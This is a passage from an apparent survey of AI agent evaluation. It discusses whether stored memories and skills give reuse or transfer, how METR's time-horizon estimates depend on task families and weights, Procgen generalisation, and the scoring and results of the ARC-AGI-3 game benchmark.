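Most of the lead remained, which is good evidence that the workflows help beyond the template that produced them. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the agent builds its memory during the test, separately for each website, so a smaller test also gives it less to learn from. On the map site, its success rate rose quickly over about the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. The smaller set has 32 map tasks and 24 forum tasks, so the test ended before the agent could reach that point. A random sample of the same size that allowed repeated templates would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter test.

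The baseline's 15.0% also looks like an error. Its scores on the five individual sites range from 14.8% to 25.5% and average about 19%. If its overall score were near 19%, the lead on all tasks would be 16 or 17 points, and the drop to 12.7 points would be small enough to be due to chance.

Choosing one task per template doesn't remove all repetition either, because some of WebArena's templates are paraphrases of others.

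Mind2Web allows a stricter test because it holds out whole categories of website. When the agent received randomly chosen workflows from other categories, it got 32.6% of individual steps right, compared with 18.6% for an earlier agent called MindAct. But it completed only 0.7% of whole tasks, compared with 1.0% for MindAct. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the workflows may not explain all of the gain in correct steps.

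### DeltaReplay and the closest record in memory

In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of a stored run depends on its similarity to the new task. They saved successful runs from 42 of the 116 templates in AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, and tested agents on one task from every template. For 20 of these tasks, memory held a run with exactly the same goal. For 22, it held a run of the same template with different values, such as another contact or amount. For 48, it held only other tasks in the same app, and for 26 it held nothing from the app.

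The agent DeltaReplay decides at each step how to use its record of an earlier task. If the screen matches and the recorded step contains no values from the old task, the agent repeats the action without calling the language model. If the step contains an old value, such as a name, the agent substitutes the new one. If no recorded step fits, the agent uses the language model to choose an action, as it would without memory.

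The table shows each agent's success rate and average time per step. All four agents use the same model, Qwen3.8-Flash. One puts the most similar records into the prompt at every step, and GUI-explorer adds notes about what particular actions do.

| Agent | Same task (20) | Same template (22) | Same app (48) | Nothing from the app (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.0%, 21.7 s | 63.6%, 19.5 s | 39.6%, 27.9 s | 30.8%, 23.1 s |
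| Records in the prompt | 80.0%, 32.2 s | 77.3%, 31.8 s | 25.0%, 38.0 s | 11.5%, 32.8 s |
| GUI-explorer | 80.0%, 19.0 s | 86.4%, 15.9 s | 29.2%, 20.7 s | 23.1%, 18.2 s |
| DeltaReplay | 90.0%, 9.3 s | 86.4%, 12.6 s | 41.7%, 24.8 s | 34.6%, 19.0 s |

Agents can be compared fairly only within the same column. Memory contains only successful runs, so the tasks in the first two columns come from templates the agent had already solved once, and these tasks are easier on average.

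DeltaReplay solved five more same-template tasks than the agent without memory. With records only from other tasks in the same app, it solved one more. That gain is no more than chance, because it also solved one more task in apps where it had no records to use. Its benefit therefore came almost entirely from templates it had stored. Putting records into the prompt also helped with stored templates, but the agent then solved seven fewer of the 48 same-app tasks and five fewer of the 26 tasks in apps without records.

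Even within a template, the agent had to adapt the record. A script that repeated the recorded actions without changes solved 2 of the 22 same-template tasks. When Bai and colleagues forced the agent to follow the best available record at every step, it solved 10, fewer than the 14 it solved without memory.

DeltaReplay also had information that a real phone agent wouldn't get. It finds records by the benchmark's task identifiers, which always show whether it has encountered the template before. The other two memory agents had to search by similarity, which may explain part of their losses.

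A smaller test on a physical phone suggests that partly matching records can help. SPA-Bench groups its tasks into families in which each task extends an easier one. For 15 tasks, memory held only an easier task from the same family. Agents without memory solved none of these, while DeltaReplay solved five with one language model and seven with another. The zeros are partly a result of how the tasks were grouped, because any task that an agent had solved without memory went into the same-task group. Another 18 tasks had no record from their family in memory and were selected in nearly the same way. On these, DeltaReplay solved only two more than the agent without memory. Sharing first steps with a recorded task therefore probably helped, but by less than the raw difference suggests.

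### Workplace skills and changes of job role

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark for the transfer of stored skills. It has 382 workplace tasks from six technology jobs, such as data scientist and project manager. The tasks draw on 22 skills, each a document of instructions for work such as handling PDF files or spreadsheets. Every task specifies which skills it needs, so failing to retrieve the right one can't affect the score.

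In one experiment, 13 models answered each task with no skill, with a handwritten skill and with a skill written by a language model. Skills raised the share of fully solved tasks by 2.8 points on average. That figure uses whichever version worked better for each model, which slightly favours the skills. In another experiment, a language model read records of failed attempts and revised the handwritten skills once. This added 5.2 points on average, with gains between 3.7 and 6.7. The two averages shouldn't be added, because the revision always started from the handwritten skills, even where the model-written version was better.

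Revision can also make a skill specific to one job. Revising the PDF skill on project managers' tasks raised results on those tasks by 11.7 points, and revising it for data scientists raised results on their tasks by 6.2. When Belikova and colleagues swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers often need a summary of a PDF, whereas data scientists need to extract its data, so advice for one purpose can hinder the other. This evidence covers only one skill and two jobs.

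Skills can fit their training tasks too closely even when the job stays the same. When EvoSkill, a program that revises skills after failures, learned from a narrow set of runs, the share of checks passed rose 14.9 points on its training tasks but fell 2.7 points on held-out tasks. Another system, Hermes, learned from more varied runs and gained 3.7 points on its training tasks and 18.0 on held-out ones. But only two of the five systems tested did much better on held-out tasks when they learned from varied runs, and the other three changed by less than three points.

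### When a retrieved routine does harm

Feng and colleagues found that stored skills can make an agent worse on average. They tested 11 models on three benchmarks of app, office and data-science work. Skills made from whole tasks lowered the average success rate from 22.1% to 20.9% when stored as text, and to 18.0% when stored as code. Another agent divided each task into parts and saved one skill per part. Its success rate rose from 24.8% to 26.7% with text and to 25.3% with code.

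The researchers attribute the difference to the steps that tasks share. Booking a flight and booking a hotel share steps such as logging in and paying, but a routine for the whole flight booking also includes choosing airports. The smaller skills also worked better with the agent that doesn't divide its tasks, so at least part of the benefit came from the skills themselves.

Results varied widely between models. When GPT-OSS-120B used code skills made from whole tasks, its score fell from 27.3% to 1.0% on AppWorld and from 32.3% to 5.0% on OfficeBench. This one model accounts for almost half of the average loss from such skills.

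Some failures come from small mismatches between a stored hint and the new task. *Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebArena task that asks for the top three items in a list. The closest stored hint, from a task about the top two, was to read the first two rows. Retrieved hints still raised the average success rate from 27.1% to 31.4%, although with them the agent failed at least ten tasks it had solved without them.

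*STRATA* (2026) describes a task in a simulated science laboratory where the goal was to find a living thing. An agent with memory retrieved a stored procedure that matched the task's wording but had the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100. An agent without memory solved the task.

Memories of relevant experience can also make an agent perform worse, depending on how they are stored. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored the same earlier runs either as cleaned-up records or as short written skills. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded in 59% of attempts without memory, 45% with records of five successful runs and 75% with a skill made from those runs. The records included detours and irrelevant details, which can distract an agent or use up its time. But records raised the success rate of Google's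 Gemini agent on the same benchmark from 50% to 62%.

### Splits that separate reuse from transfer

Many tests of memory use new instances of stored templates. Wang and colleagues evaluated *Mem-π*, a model that writes hints for an agent, on 33 WorkArena templates. They used 20 random seeds of each template for training and 10 others for testing. The hints raised the agent's success rate from 42.0% to 50.3%, but every test task came from a template that the hint-writing model had been trained on. The result therefore measures reuse and does not show how much the hints would help with new kinds of office work.

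*MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agents saved experience from 39 tasks, then attempted 134 new ones with their memory frozen. Agents using Agent Workflow Memory scored 73.6%, compared with 69.4% for agents without memory. Freezing the memory prevents learning during the test, but ALFWorld has only six types of task, so the new tasks mostly call for familiar procedures.

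Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PlugMem*, used one instance of each WebArena task template to build memory and the remaining instances as the test. They describe the results as transfer, although memory held a run from every template in the test. Their memory system raised success from 43.6% to 58.4% on the shop and from 39.2% to 55.2% on GitLab. Without the human demonstrations that the researchers added before the test, the gains were smaller, at 8.7 and 11.8 points.

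The scores from the memory-building phase are a better test of transfer. Each template appeared only once there, so any help from memory had to come from other templates. The gains were 10.5 points on the shop and 13.6 on GitLab, slightly larger than the later gains without demonstrations, so having seen the template before made no visible difference. But the evidence is weak, because the memory-building sets had only 38 and 37 tasks and the scores without memory came from earlier work.

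The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends separating three cases: near-duplicates of a stored task, new variants from the same family, and different tasks that share some structure with it. It also asks researchers to keep the model, tools and computing budget the same with and without memory. Applied to templates, its advice leads to tests like these:

| Test tasks | What memory must exclude | What a gain measures |
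|---|---|---|
| New values in stored templates | The test instances and their answers | Reuse |
| New templates in the same app | All instances and paraphrases of the test templates | Transfer between tasks |
| Tasks in a new app or job | Everything from that app or job | Transfer between settings |

Belikova and colleagues made AFTER suitable for the last of these by letting researchers hold out whole job roles. They also divided the tasks for each combination of role and skill into training, validation and test sets, so that developers can use the validation tasks to choose between versions of a skill without tuning the skill to the test tasks.

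Comparing results across rows of the table would mix the effect of memory with differences in difficulty. It's better to run the same test tasks with two memories of equal size, one that includes runs from the tasks' templates and one that doesn't. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the tasks without memory, 45% with runs from other templates and 60% with runs from the same templates. Of the 20 points gained, five would be transfer and 15 would depend on having stored the template. The tests of Agent Workflow Memory and DeltaReplay didn't hold both the tasks and the memory size constant.

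The survey also recommends reporting how often memory causes harm. On the 42 AndroidWorld tasks whose templates were in memory, DeltaReplay solved eight that the agent without memory failed, and failed one that the agent without memory solved. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once.

Some transfer seems to occur when tasks share a difficulty. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The lessons helped only where the new tasks still caused the same kind of failure. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports moderate gains when an agent working on one user's tasks used procedures saved from another user's, though the two sets of tasks were largely different.

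### When reuse is the aim

Someone who files the same kind of expense every week wants an agent to reuse saved procedures, and cares about speed as well as success. DeltaReplay cut the time per step by more than half when its memory held the same task. On one recurring data-engineering task in AFTER, Claude used 62% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with revised skills than with handwritten ones.

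Whether memory helps overall depends on how often requests repeat. In the AndroidWorld results, putting records into the prompt raised the success rate by about 14 points when the template was in memory and lowered it by about 15 when memory held only other tasks from the same app. For a user whose requests were all of these two kinds, the method would help overall only if slightly more than half of them repeated a stored template. This threshold is rough because it is based on 70 tasks. It is lower for an agent that can tell when a record doesn't apply, and DeltaReplay showed no loss on either kind of task.

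Agents have less to reuse when their tasks seldom repeat. On the financial tasks in *FinEvolveBench* (2026), stored experience did not consistently improve the agent's performance, and some methods made it worse. The lack of repetition may not be the only reason, because those tasks also give the agent little feedback about whether it succeeded, which makes it hard to know what to save.

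## Task families in METR's time-horizon measurements

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take a person. Most benchmarks instead report the share of tasks completed. Forecasts of AI progress often use METR's estimates, but these come from only a few hundred tasks, many of which are variants of one another.

### The 50% time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in three steps:

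1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.
2. The agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. A logistic regression fits a curve to the agent's results.

The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

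The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but not necessarily on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

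METR doesn't count repetition toward a task's length. It treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Repetition can still affect the time horizon if the test includes many similar tasks.

### Crosswords and the square-root weight

Kwa and colleagues group similar tasks into families. The crossword family, for example, includes creating a 3×3 puzzle and creating a 5×5 puzzle. An agent that can do one is more likely to manage the other, so several crossword tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks.

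METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n in the regression, so the family's total weight is √n. Nine tasks in one family have a weight of 1/3 each and together count as three tasks, while a task alone in its family counts as one.

The table compares this rule with two alternatives for an invented set of ten two-hour tasks. The agent solves all nine tasks from one family and fails the tenth, which is the only task in its family. The horizons are calculated assuming that β is 1.

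| Weighting | Weight of the nine tasks together | Weight of the tenth task | Weighted success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per task | 9 | 1 | 90% | 18 hours |
| Square root | 3 | 1 | 75% | 6 hours |
| Equal per family | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 hours |

The square-root rule is a compromise between the other two. For it to be the most precise choice, the intraclass correlation would have to be 0.33 for a family of four tasks, 0.25 for a family of nine, and 0.20 for a family of 16. METR's families have between one and 20 tasks, so no single correlation justifies the rule for all of them.

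### What the two suites contain

The 2025 suite combined three collections. SWAA supplied 66 single-step questions that take people a few seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

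In January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the suite and removed 15 others (METR, 2026). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the family counts in the table, which come from the public run-level data.

| | 2025 suite | 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Task families | 50 | 79 |
| Tasks from SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench | 66, 97 and 7 | 66, 157 and 5 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
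| Long tasks that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |

Kwa and colleagues count 46 HCAST families and five SWAA families in the 2025 suite. That is already one more than Zhao's total, so the two sources probably define some families differently. By either count, SWAA has 39% of the tasks but only about a tenth of the families. Weighting tasks equally would therefore give very short tasks far more influence than weighting families equally.

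The longest tasks come from few families. The 2025 suite has only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and half of them are RE-Bench problems. The 2026 suite has 31 such tasks, but METR had to estimate the lengths of 26 of them. In a later analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length.

A handful of tasks can therefore change a leading model's horizon considerably. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out all 34 reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven, mostly because of RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation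 problems like those in RE-Bench. The skill is probably real, but it has a large effect on the horizon because there are few other long tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

Occasional failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured time horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Such failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

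### How estimates respond to weights and families

The long-run growth rate depends little on how tasks are weighted. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the trend was similar whether they weighted tasks equally or task families equally. A change that lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't alter the doubling time.

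Individual horizons depend more on which tasks are in the suite. With the 2026 suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR also changed its evaluation software, but it attributes most of the differences in horizons to the new tasks and random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

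METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling families, then tasks, then attempts. On the 2026 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from under three hours to just over 12. When METR reran five models on the 2025 tasks with the new software, their horizons changed by between 5% and 35%. Opus 4.5's changed by 7%, although its interval on those tasks ran from under two hours to over 20. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how the model would do on other families and tasks, rather than on new attempts at the same ones. METR considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

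Two statistical papers from late 2026 reanalysed these data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted flexible curves to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. One of their statistical models estimates a difficulty for each task:

difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect

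The function f can be nonlinear. The family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of all tasks in a family together, which accounts for their similarity directly, without square-root weights.

Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between two and 15 minutes, but hardly changed those of the strongest models. The similar difficulty of tasks between two and 30 minutes could be true of software work in general, or it could reflect the particular families that have tasks of those lengths.

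To check the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four, so a curve fitted to one crossword task was never tested on another. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with equal weights per task, equal weights per family and square-root weights. Their curves had better average scores than the standard one in all 12 combinations of scoring method and weighting. They did not report a separate horizon for each weighting.

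Zhao's results were more sensitive to the weights, but Zhao studied a different question, whether an agent's risk of failure per minute of human time rises or falls during a task. For each model, Zhao estimated a number that is below one if the risk rises, and resampled whole families 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. The table shows how many leading models had an interval entirely below one.

| Tasks and weights | 2025 suite | 2026 suite |
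|---|---|---|
| All tasks, square-root weights | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All tasks, equal weights per task | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

With equal weights, three fewer models in the 2026 suite had an interval below one. Excluding the tasks whose lengths METR had estimated left no models with such an interval. A conclusion that seems firm for most models can therefore depend on the weights and the choice of tasks, even when the intervals account for task families.

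Zhao's interpretation also requires the early part of a long task to be as difficult as a short task, but an experiment cast doubt on this. Qwen3-8B was given a chain of simple calculations that all had the same form. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps.

### METR's tests on other work

Kwa and colleagues ran three tests of whether their results extend beyond the original suite. In one, they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and treated all problems from one project as a family. Horizons also grew exponentially on this set, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The faster growth may come from poor time estimates. Four problems labelled as taking less than 15 minutes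 took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

METR also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. However, progress was equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. No task had more than eight of the features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15, so these tasks don't cover the messiest work.

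In the remaining test, agents worked on a few real problems in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and agents did not solve it in about 30 attempts. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, which an experienced employee may finish in a few minutes.

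Horizons outside software can be very different. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, so the growth trend seems to apply to other work better than any particular horizon does.

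In some domains, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI will succeed at it, which makes a time horizon hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and software can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't check. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

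### Criticism from outside METR

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay, objects that the horizons of leading models rose from one to four hours during 2025, a range with only 14 tasks in the suite. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could train a model on similar problems and extend its horizon if the model then solved one or two more of the 14 tasks. Developers may do this unintentionally, because they want their models to be good at these subjects anyway.

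A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since it also appears with other curves. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the number and range of tasks are among the measure's main limitations. Neither reply shows how much of the progress came from skills developers had deliberately trained. A better test would use new families of equally long tasks, in subjects that developers have less reason to train for.

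Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that models may have seen some of the answers, because about 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. METR reports a lower share for its 2026 suite, where 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks (about 18%) have public instructions and solutions. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, and a contest problem can have a solution online even if METR never published its own version. When METR compares results with and without the public tasks, it removes only the tasks it counts as public.

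Another essay, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's alternative curves for recent models mostly lengthened the 80% horizon, by up to a factor of two, so the two analyses differ on whether the horizons are too long or too short. The variation in difficulty matters to someone who needs reliable work, because an agent may fail consistently on some short tasks.

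### Scores that rise together

Kwa and colleagues argue that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks might be capable more generally, because performance in different areas has tended to improve together. In their data, this holds for two sets of software tasks. Six models had horizons of 6 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks and from under one minute to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The models ranked in almost the same order on both, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two horizons was about 0.93.

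The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, extends this idea to many benchmarks by combining their scores into one scale. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, which is evidence that models have gained abilities useful for many kinds of task. If success on each benchmark depended only on routines for its own tasks, a single number would summarise a model's scores poorly. This pattern is weaker evidence about work that no benchmark covers, because developers can improve many benchmark skills at once by training on more of them.

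Correlations across several years are also weak evidence about how models released at the same time compare, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, GPT-4o and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released within two months of each other in 2024, both had horizons of about six minutes on SWE-bench Verified. On METR's own tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was 18 minutes and GPT-4o's was nine. Part of that difference could be chance, because METR's 95% interval for GPT-4o on those tasks ran from about four to 18 minutes.

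## Games with unseen levels and games with unseen rules

METR's suite contains kinds of software work that developers already have reasons to train for. Game designers can avoid this problem by inventing rules that exist nowhere else. Earlier research on games made a smaller change by testing agents on new levels of a game they had practised.

### Procgen and the number of training levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. In one of them, CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles to reach a gold coin. Each game is in effect a template, from which software generates an almost unlimited supply of levels, or instances, by varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear.

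Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on levels outside the training set. Every agent practised for 200 million steps, so those with more levels spent less time on each. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on the training levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The researchers recommend 500 training levels as a standard test because agents begin to generalize at around that number, although the gap at 500 levels was still large in most games. A small gap can also mean that agents did badly on both sets, as happened in some games.

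In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because adding levels leaves less practice for each one. An agent averages two million steps per level with 100 levels, but only 2,000 with 100,000. What it learned on one level must have helped on others.

A second experiment removed the variety by making agents always play the same levels in the same order and start again from the first level whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels of most games. Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. Agents that memorise sequences in Atari games exploit the same lack of variety.

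Enough variety within a template can therefore force an agent to learn a general method for that template. But the figure of 10,000 is a poor guide to how many levels language-model agents would need, because Procgen's agents started with no knowledge.

New levels don't test whether an agent can play a new game. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks Procgen as the easiest of the benchmarks it uses, because the character and the objects stay the same and only colours and layouts vary. An agent that has mastered CoinRun has already learned that the goal is to reach the coin, but in another game it would have to find out the goal. PHYRE's cross-template test comes closer to testing an agent on a new game, though the physics is the same in every puzzle.

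The organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition evaluated submissions on four unpublished games as well as the 16 public ones, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Competitors could tune their training methods to the public games but not to the other four.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to prefer unfamiliar tasks. Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. This efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differed from that experience. If two programs play a game equally well after one has practised for an hour and the other for a thousand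 years, they have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently. Chollet argues that a test must control for priors and experience, because a developer who can supply unlimited amounts of either can make a system highly skilled at any task even if it generalizes very little.

For the same reason, a task should be new to the developer as well as to the system, as in a held-out template test. Otherwise the developer's skill can raise the score, as STeP's hand-written policies did on WebArena. Chollet calls success on tasks that are new to both "developer-aware generalization".

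The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough to justify testing agents on unfamiliar tasks.

### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a benchmark of unfamiliar games in March 2026. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts, using up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, though most games allow only some of these.

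The game comes with no instructions, so the model has to find out what each action does, what the objects are, and what counts as winning. At launch, the prompt told the model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to reply. The designers used only ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, and conventions such as green for "go".

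Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine mechanics the player has already met. In *ls20*, one of the public games, random actions complete the first level about once in 355 attempts. The designers' general limit for a level was one random completion in 10,000 attempts.

The designers also checked that the games differ. They rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. As described, this test is lenient. Suppose the shortest solution to each game has 100 lines. The pair fails only if a joint program needs no more than 100 lines, which means one game's solution already solves the other. Two games that share 90 of their 100 lines would pass, because the joint program would have 110. Still, the idea is useful for any templated benchmark, because it compares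 the solutions to tasks instead of their wording.

The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), and are the only games available to most outside researchers. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test models over the internet, so the companies that run the models could in principle record them. It reserves another 55 fully private games for a competition in which systems run offline. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

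*tu93*, a public game, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played it with software that let the model write and run code. The model first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then a second for the rules of combat and a third for the patrols' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened on the screen, so the model could notice when it had misunderstood a rule. These programs could help on a level with a different layout, where a memorised route would not.

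### Scoring actions against people

A player who tries every possible action may eventually win without understanding the game. The score therefore depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²

The foundation caps this score slightly above 100% so that an agent gains little from finding an extreme shortcut. Restarting a level counts as an action but thinking does not, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

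The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first four levels, as efficiently as a person, scores 10/21, or 48%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of them, it scores a quarter of that, or 12%. The benchmark score is the plain average over games, so each game has equal weight, as each template does in a template average.

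The human figure h is roughly the median number of actions among only those people who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person may not solve them all.

The score also differs from Chollet's definition of intelligence because the score counts an agent's experience within the game but not what it learned in training. Two models with the same score could have had very different amounts of practice on similar games. The foundation protects against this mainly by using novel private games.

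### General models on private games

At launch, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. A model that completed only the first of six levels, but did so as efficiently as a person, would score 4.8%. In most games, the leading models of March 2026 must therefore have failed the introductory level or used far more actions than people did.

Scores then rose very quickly, from 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, according to the foundation's official table, ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores depend heavily on how a model keeps track of earlier moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines two set-ups. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's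 figures with those from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the foundation's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter consists of general features that developers offer for any long task, so its higher scores don't come from strategies written for these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to finish all six levels of the public game *cd82*. No leading model on the official leaderboard had completed more than the game's first level. A low score can therefore mean that a model lost track of what it had discovered, even if it could work out the rules.

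With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now reports that once a leading model has learned a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. The run that scored 99.9% was still expensive, at about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. Human participants earned about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

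This is much stronger evidence of transfer than success on new Procgen levels. A few stored procedures could not solve 55 games with such different rules, though a large collection of procedures learned from similar games might help. Smaller models do far worse on the same games; Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is listed at 2.8%.

### Systems built for the benchmark

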